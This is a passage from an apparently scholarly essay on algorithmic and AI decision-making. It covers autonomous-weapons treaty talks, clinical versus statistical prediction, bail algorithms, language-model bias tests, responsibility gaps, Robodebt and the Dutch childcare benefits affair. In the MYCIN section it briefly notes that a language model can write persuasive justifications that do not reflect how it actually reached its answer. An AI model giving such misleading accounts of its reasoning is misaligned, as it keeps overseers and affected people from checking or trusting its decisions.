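Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked government experts to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries considered the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later. On 5 September 2026, according to Arab News, all 128 member states agreed on a text that defines these weapons.

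The next step was to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes a plan that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer published in October. The plan called for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft treaty by 2028. Seven countries wanted to go faster, with 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027.

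The member states met in Geneva from 16 November and finished in the early hours of 21 November. Jurist reports that they gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Because of the consensus rule, their opposition was enough to block a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them.

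Reactions differed. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement by the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcoming "a significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots called the result the lowest common denominator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

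The public dispute was mostly about whether existing law is adequate, and much less about dignity. But the Red Cross also wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a phrase that raises the same issue as the fourth premise. One commander might approve every target, while another might approve only a district and a type of vehicle and leave the rest to the software. Both could claim to be in control, but only the first has considered the people in each attack. The experts have until 2028 to draft their provisions and to recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol.

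## The argument that machines decide better than people

Arkin's case for robots in war, that they would not kill out of fear or revenge, has a civilian counterpart:

1. People are owed accurate and consistent decisions.
2. In some fields, machines give them such decisions more often than other people do.
3. A worse decision harms the person who receives it, even if a human being made it with care.
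4. Refusing to use machines in those fields therefore harms the very people whom the refusal is meant to honour.

Many people dislike having a machine judge them, but on this argument they may still be better off.

The first premise assumes that a decision has a right answer. The argument therefore works best for decisions that depend on a prediction, such as whether a defendant will come back to court, which anyone can check later. It works less well for deciding how much blame he deserves, because that is not a matter of fact and no one can tell from old records which judge got it right. Researchers have tested the second premise on decisions that depend on predictions for almost a century.

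### Clinicians and formulas

Psychologists call a prediction clinical when a person weighs the information in their head, and statistical or mechanical when a fixed rule combines it. The "clinician" may be a parole officer or a college dean.

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the first comparison of the two methods to a 1928 study of 3,000 men on parole in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess listed 21 facts about each man and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

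In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. The statistical method did at least as well in every study. In one study from 1943, college counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing them and reading an eight-page form, test results and an interviewer's notes. A formula that used only a test score and school grades was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

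By 1996 Grove and Meehl had 136 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with a formula's, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure. They counted a method as better only if the gap was fairly large, roughly the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. The formula was better in 64 studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and the other 64 were close to a tie. Clinicians usually had more information than the formula used, and their experience made little or no difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis that Grove, Zald and colleagues published in 2000, put the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10%.

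Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out a formula that imitated that clinician's judgements. Every formula matched the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated. The formula contained no information that the clinician lacked, but it applied the clinician's own approach the same way every time. Fifteen studies have found this effect, though it is small.

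These results support the second premise only modestly, because nearly half the studies were close to a tie. Grove and Meehl say that ties should count in favour of the formula because it usually costs less. That gives a hospital a financial reason to use the formula, but it will not persuade someone who thinks human attention is worth paying for.

### Who goes to jail before trial

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home until the trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could have made these decisions better than judges in New York City did.

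The records show what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. If the algorithm would have released a man the judge jailed, nobody knows whether he would have come back to court. The algorithm cannot simply treat him like released defendants with the same record, because the judge may have noticed something the record leaves out.

One way round this relies on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Their defendants are similar on average, and the researchers know how all of the lenient judge's 90 behaved. They have the algorithm choose ten of those 90 whom it would have jailed. If fewer of the remaining 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm picked the extra ten better than the strict judge did. The lenient judge had already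 jailed the first ten, so this tests only the algorithm's choice of whom else to jail.

Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated replacing the judges with the algorithm, which meant estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Using the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to return to court. The algorithm could have achieved such gains while reducing racial disparities.

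These are the best results of a simulation, not of a test in real courts. But even if the reduction in jailing were half as large, about 200 of every 1,000 people in jail could have waited for trial at home. The third premise is hard to reject in their case, since a man who loses his job because a judge misjudged him gains little from the judge being human.

A later study gives a more cautious estimate of how many judges err. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Ashesh Rambachan's finding that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour. This estimate does not show that most judges make such mistakes.

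### When people overrule the machine

An obvious compromise is to let the machine recommend and a person decide. Meehl's own example shows the appeal. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but the researcher then learns that the professor is in a hip cast with a broken leg. It would be absurd to keep to the 84% estimate.

Grove and Meehl accept this but doubt that professionals are good at spotting real "broken legs". When a professional agrees with a formula, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If professionals are no more accurate overall, their departures from the formula cannot be right more often than wrong. But many of those departures may be due to inconsistency, which could hide a smaller number of good ones. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the good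 departures from the inconsistent ones.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States who saw an algorithm's recommendations and often overruled them. To avoid penalising judges merely for being lenient, the researchers compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

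On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. But the remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

The two groups of judges were similar in age, politics and experience, though the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way, but they seem to have differed in how they used facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more to characteristics such as race. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent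 crime, the weaker judges also overreacted by jailing more low-risk defendants who had nothing to do with it. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence about the judges' reasons suggestive.

The findings count against letting every judge overrule the algorithm, since more people then commit misconduct or go to jail needlessly. They also count against a total ban, since some judges notice what the algorithm misses. A court that let only those judges overrule it would have to measure every judge's record, which few judges would welcome.

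Angelova and colleagues cite mixed results from other fields. Managers who often overruled hiring recommendations hired worse employees. Most of doctors' departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no basis in measurable differences between patients. Yet doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense. Radiologists who saw an algorithm's predictions were no more accurate on average unless they also had information about the patient's background.

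A recommendation can also change judges' decisions without giving them new information about the defendant. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common. Albright thinks the recommendation changed how risky certain decisions were for judges, perhaps because a judge can point to it if the decision turns out badly. A court that adopts an algorithm only as advice may therefore delegate more of the decision than it intends.

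### Language models as judges

The bail studies and the older comparisons concern formulas. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested five language models from 2025 on invented legal and everyday cases. Each case had two versions that differed in one detail, and Liu compared that detail's effect on the models with its effect on people in earlier studies.

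| Detail changed | Effect on people | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| A prestigious company discriminated, not an ordinary one | 3 times the compensation | 1.6 to 3.0 times |
| The thief was a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
| The defence's expert came from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence 1.5 points likelier on a 10-point scale | 0.1 to 0.6 points |
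| A classmate broke a student's tablet | Student rated 0.5 points more moral on a 9-point scale | 0.5 to 1.9 points |

Prestige mostly influenced the models' judgments less than people's, but the models tended to judge victims more favourably than people did. Not every difference is a bias, since a doctor who steals from patients arguably betrays more trust than a receptionist who does the same. The human figures come from studies that used somewhat different cases, and developers have since replaced these models.

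The first premise also requires consistency. In Liu's most worrying result, Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded anything from $20 million to $325 million when given the same discrimination case repeatedly. A court could run a model many times and take the middle answer, which would make the awards steadier but not necessarily right.

Results for current systems therefore depend on the task and on what researchers measure. In the 2026 study of pain treatment, models showed no clear racial or sex bias, while small models from 2024 rarely produced the same ranking when given the same homeless households again. Unlike the bail research, none of these three studies compared decisions with what people went on to do. The long record of successful prediction by formulas is not evidence that language models predict as well, even if many now do.

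### Grudges, tiredness and inherited prejudice

Another argument for machines is that their decisions don't vary with mood or fatigue. Liu cites a study of Israeli parole boards, in which prisoners had about a 65% chance of a favourable ruling just after a meal break and almost no chance just before the next one. Critics replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers tended to come last in each session, so hunger may explain much less of the difference than news reports suggested. Liu also cites evidence that asylum officials and judges who have just approved one case are less likely to approve the next.

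A formula can reproduce the biases of the people whose decisions it imitates, even though it has no moods or grudges of its own. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that, in the 1980s, had far more applicants than places. The school developed a program to sort applications, using its staff's earlier choices as a model. The program marked down women and people from immigrant families, as the staff had done. According to a British medical journal, the program was "merely reflecting" a bias "already in the system".

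Reinhardt argues in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* that having no ill will is not a defence. She starts from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's view that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them, and that whether it does depends on the social setting, not on anyone's intentions. On Robben Island, the South African prison where Nelson Mandela was held, black prisoners had to wear short trousers while others wore long ones. Shorts suited the climate, but they marked grown men as boys. An algorithm could also draw a demeaning distinction, even by combining harmless-looking data in a way no developer foresaw. Her argument fits a treatment account of dehumanisation.

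Machines can also repeat the same mistake about the same person. Suppose that three employers each wrongly reject 5% of good applicants, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all three reject a given good applicant is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. If all three use the same program, which also wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants and makes the same mistake each time, the chance is one in 20, even though the program is no less accurate than the employers were.

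The one advantage of that uniformity is that it makes bias easier to find and correct. A medical school can run its program on thousands of old applications, changing only the applicant's sex, and measure the difference in the results. It cannot do this with a committee whose members have moved on. If somebody runs the test and cares about the result, the school can correct the program, and the correction will apply to every later decision.

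### Being treated as an individual

Even an accurate and unprejudiced formula may seem not to treat people as individuals. *Differences that make a difference* gives the example of an ambitious young woman whose prospective employer expects that women will leave work to raise children. She may fairly protest, "Don't judge me by my group!"

Statistics about a group can still be a good guide to one person's chances, as when the surgeon warns a patient about the risk of an operation, but someone has to decide which group to use. Grove and Meehl illustrate the problem with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. They start with the figure for white men of 75, which rises when they add his damaged heart valve and falls when they add that he walks five miles a day and no longer smokes. Each figure is correct for its group. Ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups, many too small to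 yield a reliable figure. The young woman's complaint may then be that the employer used too large a group when it could easily have learned more about her.

Grove and Meehl also answer the charge that using statistics treats people as objects. They think a professional who uses a less accurate method because it feels warmer is using the client as a means to that feeling, which Kant forbids. A doctor can choose a treatment by statistics and still explain it kindly. This is a fair reply to professionals who defend their intuition out of pride. It is less convincing when the client wants a hearing, because a professional who gives her one is not indulging himself.

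Philosophers have tried to say what it means to treat someone as an individual. It cannot mean never generalising. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, imagines a five-year-old lost in a supermarket who sees an adult in uniform and expects help. The child does nothing wrong by judging a stranger according to the group the stranger appears to belong to.

In 2011 the Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed that we treat someone as an individual if and only if we take into account all the relevant information reasonably available to us. The information may be statistical. On this view, the employer does wrong only if it ignores something it could reasonably have found out about the young woman, such as her plans.

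In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) describes the duty to treat people as individuals as a form of recognition respect. His later version, which Beeghly quotes, has two conditions. First, we must give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has used her autonomy to shape her life, where that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. Second, when we predict her choices, we must not belittle her capacity to make them for herself. The second condition allows us to predict that a woman will probably pick up a baby at a party, but not to assume that her biology leaves her no choice.

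Eidelson objects that Lippert-Rasmussen has turned a particular way of wronging people into a general duty to be careful with evidence. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, agree, but they also criticise Eidelson's account. They argue that wrongly locking someone up disregards her autonomy without obviously disregarding her individuality, so autonomy and individuality cannot be the same. They propose that the duty is to take proper notice of people as agents, including what they do as members of a group such as a team or organisation.

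The usual reply to this objection is that human judges also generalise. An official who believes a claimant because she answered without hesitation relies on a rule of thumb about how honest people talk. Liu and Liang (2020) discuss the same challenge with the example of someone who calls another person "sweetie". This suggests a relationship only because people who talk like that usually have one, even though it looks like evidence about one particular couple. If so, humans and formulas differ in which generalisations they use and how carefully those generalisations have been checked, and the ones in formulas have often been checked more carefully.

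### One fact the model cannot read

Suppose the woman whose benefit stopped after a flag had a high score because she had changed address twice in four months, which often went with fraud in past cases. Her paper file contains a letter from a women's refuge explaining that she moved to escape a violent partner. The model has a field for changes of address but none for the reasons, and nobody has scanned the letter.

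On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, an agency that stops her money on the score alone fails to treat her as an individual, because the letter is relevant and the agency has it on file. The agency also fails on Eidelson's account, because leaving her partner was a choice that shaped her life and the agency ignored it.

If the letter had instead said that she moved because a fire destroyed her flat, she would have made no choice, so Eidelson's first condition would hardly apply, but her complaint would seem just as strong. This favours Lippert-Rasmussen's account, at least for benefit claims. He may only be describing a duty to be careful with evidence, but that care is most of what she is asking for. Eidelson's account may still explain why ignoring the refuge's letter would be a greater insult than ignoring a letter about a fire.

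The letter is statistical evidence. Of the 585 flagged people, 90, or about 15%, were ineligible. Suppose a tenth of the eligible people in this group have a letter like hers that the agency can check, but only one in a hundred of the ineligible people do. Then about 50 eligible people and one ineligible person have letters, so her chance of being ineligible falls to about 2%. An agency that thought a missed case ten times as bad as a false alarm would flag people only if their chance of being ineligible was at least 9%.

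It is also close to a broken leg in Meehl's sense. A phone call to the refuge can confirm it, and it explains the fact that raised her score. An official's feeling that she sounded honest has neither advantage, and the bail studies suggest that most officials would do better to ignore such feelings. An agency could therefore let its staff overrule the score for facts they can check, and ask them to record the fact they relied on.

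Whether the letter counts as "reasonably available" depends on whose circumstances one considers. Beeghly illustrates this problem with a restaurant employee in the 1960s who would lose his job if he took the time to get to know a gay customer instead of turning him away. Similarly, a caseworker with two hundred files to clear by evening cannot reasonably read them all, but her agency decides how many she gets. At 20 minutes each, reading the files of all 585 flagged people would take 195 hours, or about five weeks of one person's work. Reading all 10,000 would take more than 3,300 hours. The formula makes individual attention feasible here if the agency uses it to choose which files to read rather than whose money to stop.

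A language model could also read the letter once it was scanned, but when the letter is read matters too. If the agency stops payments first and reads letters only on appeal, even a legal right to human review will help only the claimants who use it, and all 495 eligible people will go without money while they wait.

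## Who is responsible when a machine decides

When an agency leaves 495 eligible people without money, they may want to know who is responsible, which can mean several things. To *cause* an outcome is to help bring it about, which a storm or a formula can do as well as a person. To be *answerable* for it is to be someone others can fairly ask for reasons, and blame if the reasons are bad. To be *liable* is to owe compensation or face a penalty under the law.

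A driver who has a first, unforeseeable seizure may cause a crash without being answerable for it. The owner of a delivery firm may be liable for a crash that one of her drivers caused, even if she chose and trained him carefully. An official may be answerable for keeping quiet about a mistake even if no court can punish him. Responsibility also includes the duties that go with particular roles, which people can settle before anything goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* discusses these duties.

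### Early positions

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008), a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. He was dismayed by how readily people confided in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people should not give computers certain decisions, even ones computers could get right. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes his view that "some acts of thought" are for humans alone. His examples included the work of judges and psychiatrists. He thought a computer might sometimes reach the correct judgement, but always on a basis that "no human being should be willing to accept", because human concerns are alien to it.

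Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replied that an outsider can still be competent. A foreign doctor may treat villagers better than anyone in the village could, and a computer that never gets an infection may be good at choosing treatments for one. Moor treated the computer's competence as a factual question and wanted evidence. Its record is enough when decisions turn out clearly right or wrong, as bets on horses do, but the reasons for its decisions matter more when they don't, as with a professor's grades. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on antibiotics, could display the rules behind its advice, and experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

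The reasons a machine gives for its decisions are weaker evidence of competence now than they were in MYCIN's time. MYCIN's explanations listed rules it had applied, but a language model can write a persuasive justification that doesn't match how it reached its answer.

Moor rejected the principle that people must always be able to overrule a computer. He imagined computer-driven cars that killed far fewer people than human drivers did, and accidents that rose sharply whenever a passenger took over. His one fixed limit was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them.

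In her 2025 reply, *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Deborah Johnson doubts that anyone can keep to this limit, because the decisions computers make involve values. She seems right. An agency that counts a missed case as ten times as harmful as a false alarm has set a priority that anyone can read and object to. If the agency tells a language model to balance hardship against the risk of fraud without specifying how, it leaves the model to set the priority.

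Moor thought a computer could cause an outcome but could not be morally or legally responsible for it. People therefore have to keep asking how the computer has shown its competence and why they should use it at all. He feared that economic pressure would discourage them from asking.

In 1992, Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argued that a computer cannot be responsible for a decision because it has no intentions, but that people who work with one can lose their own sense of responsibility. One of their examples was APACHE, a program that predicted whether patients in intensive care would survive. Its designers meant it to advise doctors deciding whether to end life support. Friedman and Kahn feared that busy staff would get used to following it and find it harder and harder to overrule, until in practice the program made the decision.

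Cummings raises the same worry about military systems in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. There is some evidence that people see computers this way. In interviews with 29 male computer science students in the mid-1990s, 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. The sample was small, and the students' answers do not show how they would act. The die-roll experiments, in which people cheated more when they left the reporting to a program, are better evidence that people can use a machine for what Bandura called displacement of responsibility.

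### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody to answer for a harm, which he called a responsibility gap. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is answerable for what a machine does only if she could foresee and control it.
2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control.
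3. The machine is not answerable either.
4. Nobody is therefore answerable for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

Sparrow's 2007 article on autonomous weapons applies similar reasoning to a weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot predict what it will do once it has learned from experience. The commander who sent it out did not choose the target. Punishing the weapon makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow added the moral premise that a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

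An agency can be answerable for its system's errors without knowing in advance whom they will harm, although critics say the argument asks for too much foresight. The owner of a savage dog is answerable for letting it loose even if she cannot know which child it will bite. Similarly, an agency whose tests show that its system wrongly flags 5% of 9,900 eligible claimants can foresee about 495 errors, even if it cannot name the people affected. It is answerable for every one of those people whose payments it stops before checking.

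In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed filling the responsibility gap in advance. Before an army uses an autonomous weapon, a senior person would agree to answer for whatever it does, which would give that person a strong reason to insist on testing. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone blameworthy, and an officer who had taken every precaution would be a scapegoat. John Danaher argued in 2016 that people who have suffered a wrong often want to punish someone who deserves it, and that neither compensation nor a volunteer satisfies that wish.

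Assigning duties works better than assigning blame. If one manager must check the error rate every month and another must make sure claimants get an answer within a week, a manager who neglects their duty is at fault, whatever the machine did.

A gap in responsibility could still arise when a system does something that careful testing did not reveal. The harm would then resemble an accident, and the law could make the delegator pay compensation without finding anyone at fault, as it does with employers. Such behaviour is more likely from a language model acting on broad instructions than from a formula. But a delegator who knows that a system is hard to predict and still gives it power over people's income must answer for that decision.

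When a large organisation causes harm, responsibility is usually difficult to assign because too many people contributed to the harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. The developer, the manager and the official can each blame the other two. That makes it hard to find out who did what, but it doesn't mean that nobody is answerable.

### How blame moves

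Even when someone is answerable for a decision, they may avoid the blame. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, describe agency laundering, in which people distance themselves from a morally suspect act by attributing the decision to an algorithm. Moor had already imagined an example, in which a company spokesman announces that a computer has decided to lay off a fifth of the staff. The computer has only worked out which fifth have the least seniority, after people chose both the number and the criterion.

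Rubel and colleagues discuss IMPACT, a system for rating teachers in the public schools of Washington, D.C. The schools dismissed teachers with roughly the lowest 2% of scores in 2010 and the lowest 5% in 2011. Much of the score came from pupils' results in annual tests, but the American Statistical Association reports that teachers account for only about 1 to 14% of the variation in such results. A teacher whose pupils were hungry or homeless could therefore lose her job over things she was not responsible for. If the officials who chose the cut-off then said that the scores had decided, they would be avoiding responsibility for their own choice.

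A school system could use a score without laundering if it published its method, defended its cut-off and listened to teachers' objections. It would then be answering for its decisions, even if some of them were wrong. Rubel and colleagues also discuss Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after reading his COMPAS score, although the program's maker warned against using it for sentencing. His sentence may well have been the same without the score. They argue that the court still wronged him, because he could not find out how the program had assessed him and use that knowledge to make his case.

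Blame can also fall on a person instead of a machine, as in the moral crumple zones that Yeung warned about. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named these zones after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator who takes the blame similarly protects the system and its makers.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. The software had failed to identify her correctly, and Uber had set the car's original emergency braking to switch off when the computer was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, whom investigators found to have been watching a show on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, but Uber had also given her a job that people do badly, monitoring a machine that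 rarely required intervention.

Both shifts in responsibility can happen in the same office. A minister may attribute a policy to the system while the clerk who signs its letters gets the complaints.

### Robodebt: the averaging rule

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used the Robodebt scheme, which involved no machine learning, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

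By law, a person's benefit depended on what she earned in each fortnight, so that help came when she needed it. The tax records the department used gave only a total for a longer period, often the whole year. The scheme divided this total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as her income for each one.

A hypothetical student works for half the year and claims benefit for the other half. Her benefit is $500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150.

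| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | $75 |

She owes nothing, but averaging makes it look as though she was overpaid by $425 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,525 in total. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, which would bring her debt to $6,077.50.

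Income averaging is reliable only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that such steady earnings are especially unlikely for students, because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide.

The computer did the division correctly, using a rule that officials had chosen. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff used the same tax figures to raise debts against people who did not respond, so the rule would have wronged the student with or without a computer. There was also no responsibility gap, since anyone could have worked out her case on paper. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina compares the scheme to giving a task to an underqualified employee, and blames human judgement instead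 of the machine. Her comparison understates the officials' responsibility, because the software did what they had asked it to do.

### The reversed burden of proof

For years the department had compared its records with tax data and picked out about 20,000 files a year. An officer checked each one, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, people had to go online and disprove the figure themselves, for periods up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. If they did not respond, the averaging went ahead. It could also go ahead if they confirmed the total for the year, because nobody warned them how the department would use the answer.

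The first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments. Trials in 2015 showed that only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have expected the system to raise debts against many people who had never seen the letter. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week. Averaging was the basis for debts against 99,404 people by late January 2017. They made up 76% of the people the online system had dealt with.

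Software made this speed possible. It also made it possible to do without the officer who might have rung the student and learned in a minute that she had worked for half the year. Officials chose to remove that officer because the expected savings depended on it, and they deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. On a treatment account of dehumanisation, this is the scheme's clearest case, since it silenced the people the department was accusing.

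An attitude account needs evidence about what the officials and ministers thought. The commission saw either obliviousness or "a callous disregard" for people who could not manage an online system. It also criticised politicians of more than one party for hostile talk about welfare, although the evidence it received indicated that fraud was minuscule. One minister had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The motives therefore seem mixed. Officials wanted to save money, which fits Rai and colleagues' account of harm for gain, while politicians talked publicly about catching people who deserved it.

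### The warnings and the bill

In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be unlawful. A document that the responsible minister signed in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. By early March the proposal for cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said no legislation was needed.

The warnings became public in December 2016, when newspapers reported many wrong debts and the main body representing community services wrote to the government about the errors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry. Officials gave him an untrue explanation of the 2014 legal advice, and his report in April 2017 did not challenge the scheme's legality. Members of a review tribunal set aside a number of debts calculated by averaging. The department corrected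 those cases, did not appeal, and kept averaging. In August 2018 outside lawyers wrote in a draft opinion that the method was not permissible, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised against it and two people had taken their cases to the Federal Court.

People, rather than a machine, hid the legal advice. The term "agency laundering" also fits the cover-up awkwardly, because ministers defended the scheme by citing the Ombudsman's report, not by blaming the computer. The popular name "Robodebt" did more to shift the blame, because it suggests that a robot raised the debts.

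The state has since proved liable on a large scale. In 2020 the government announced that it would cancel $1.751 billion in averaged debts and refund the $746 million that about 381,000 people had already paid. A class action settled for $112 million, but the lawyers reopened it after the Royal Commission uncovered new information. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement, which includes $475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. The scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion, although the budget package it belonged to was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. Some people affected by the scheme went without food, and some died by suicide.

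AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the new compensation is due before the end of 2026. According to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), parliament passed in September the bill protecting these payments.

Individuals have faced much less. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services during work on the cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corruption. It did not refer either offender for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use some of their key admissions and the remaining evidence was too weak. They are answerable for what they did, but have not been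 held criminally liable. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had also recommended changing the law so that agency heads could face disciplinary findings after leaving their posts, which would close an accountability gap unrelated to computers.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and ordered many of them to repay all their childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes in their paperwork. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk and help choose whom to investigate. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the official who reviewed a high-scoring application got no information about why the model had selected it.

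This case is closer than Robodebt to what Matthias had in mind, since no person had set the weights and the reviewing official could not see them. But people chose to include citizenship. People also applied the all-or-nothing repayment rule, which ruined recipients on the basis of a suspicion and which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. In this case ministers did lose office, because the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

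### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about giving machines far more authority than any benefits agency has given them. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand over authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that in many cases it should. As an example, supporters of this view say that once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. Moor used nearly the same example in 1979.

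Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing "life-critical" decisions to AI. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. Rivals objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI had said earlier that month that he wanted people to have agency over the future.

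Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rival executives of offering slogans. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

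The two sides are closer than they appear, since neither says it wants machines to rule and few people object in principle to a safer car. Castro describes the line between the two sides as one between machines that govern people and machines that do more of people's work. Decisions about benefits involve both. Checking a claim is a task that a machine may do more or less accurately, but stopping someone's money is also a use of state power, and that person can fairly ask someone to justify it.

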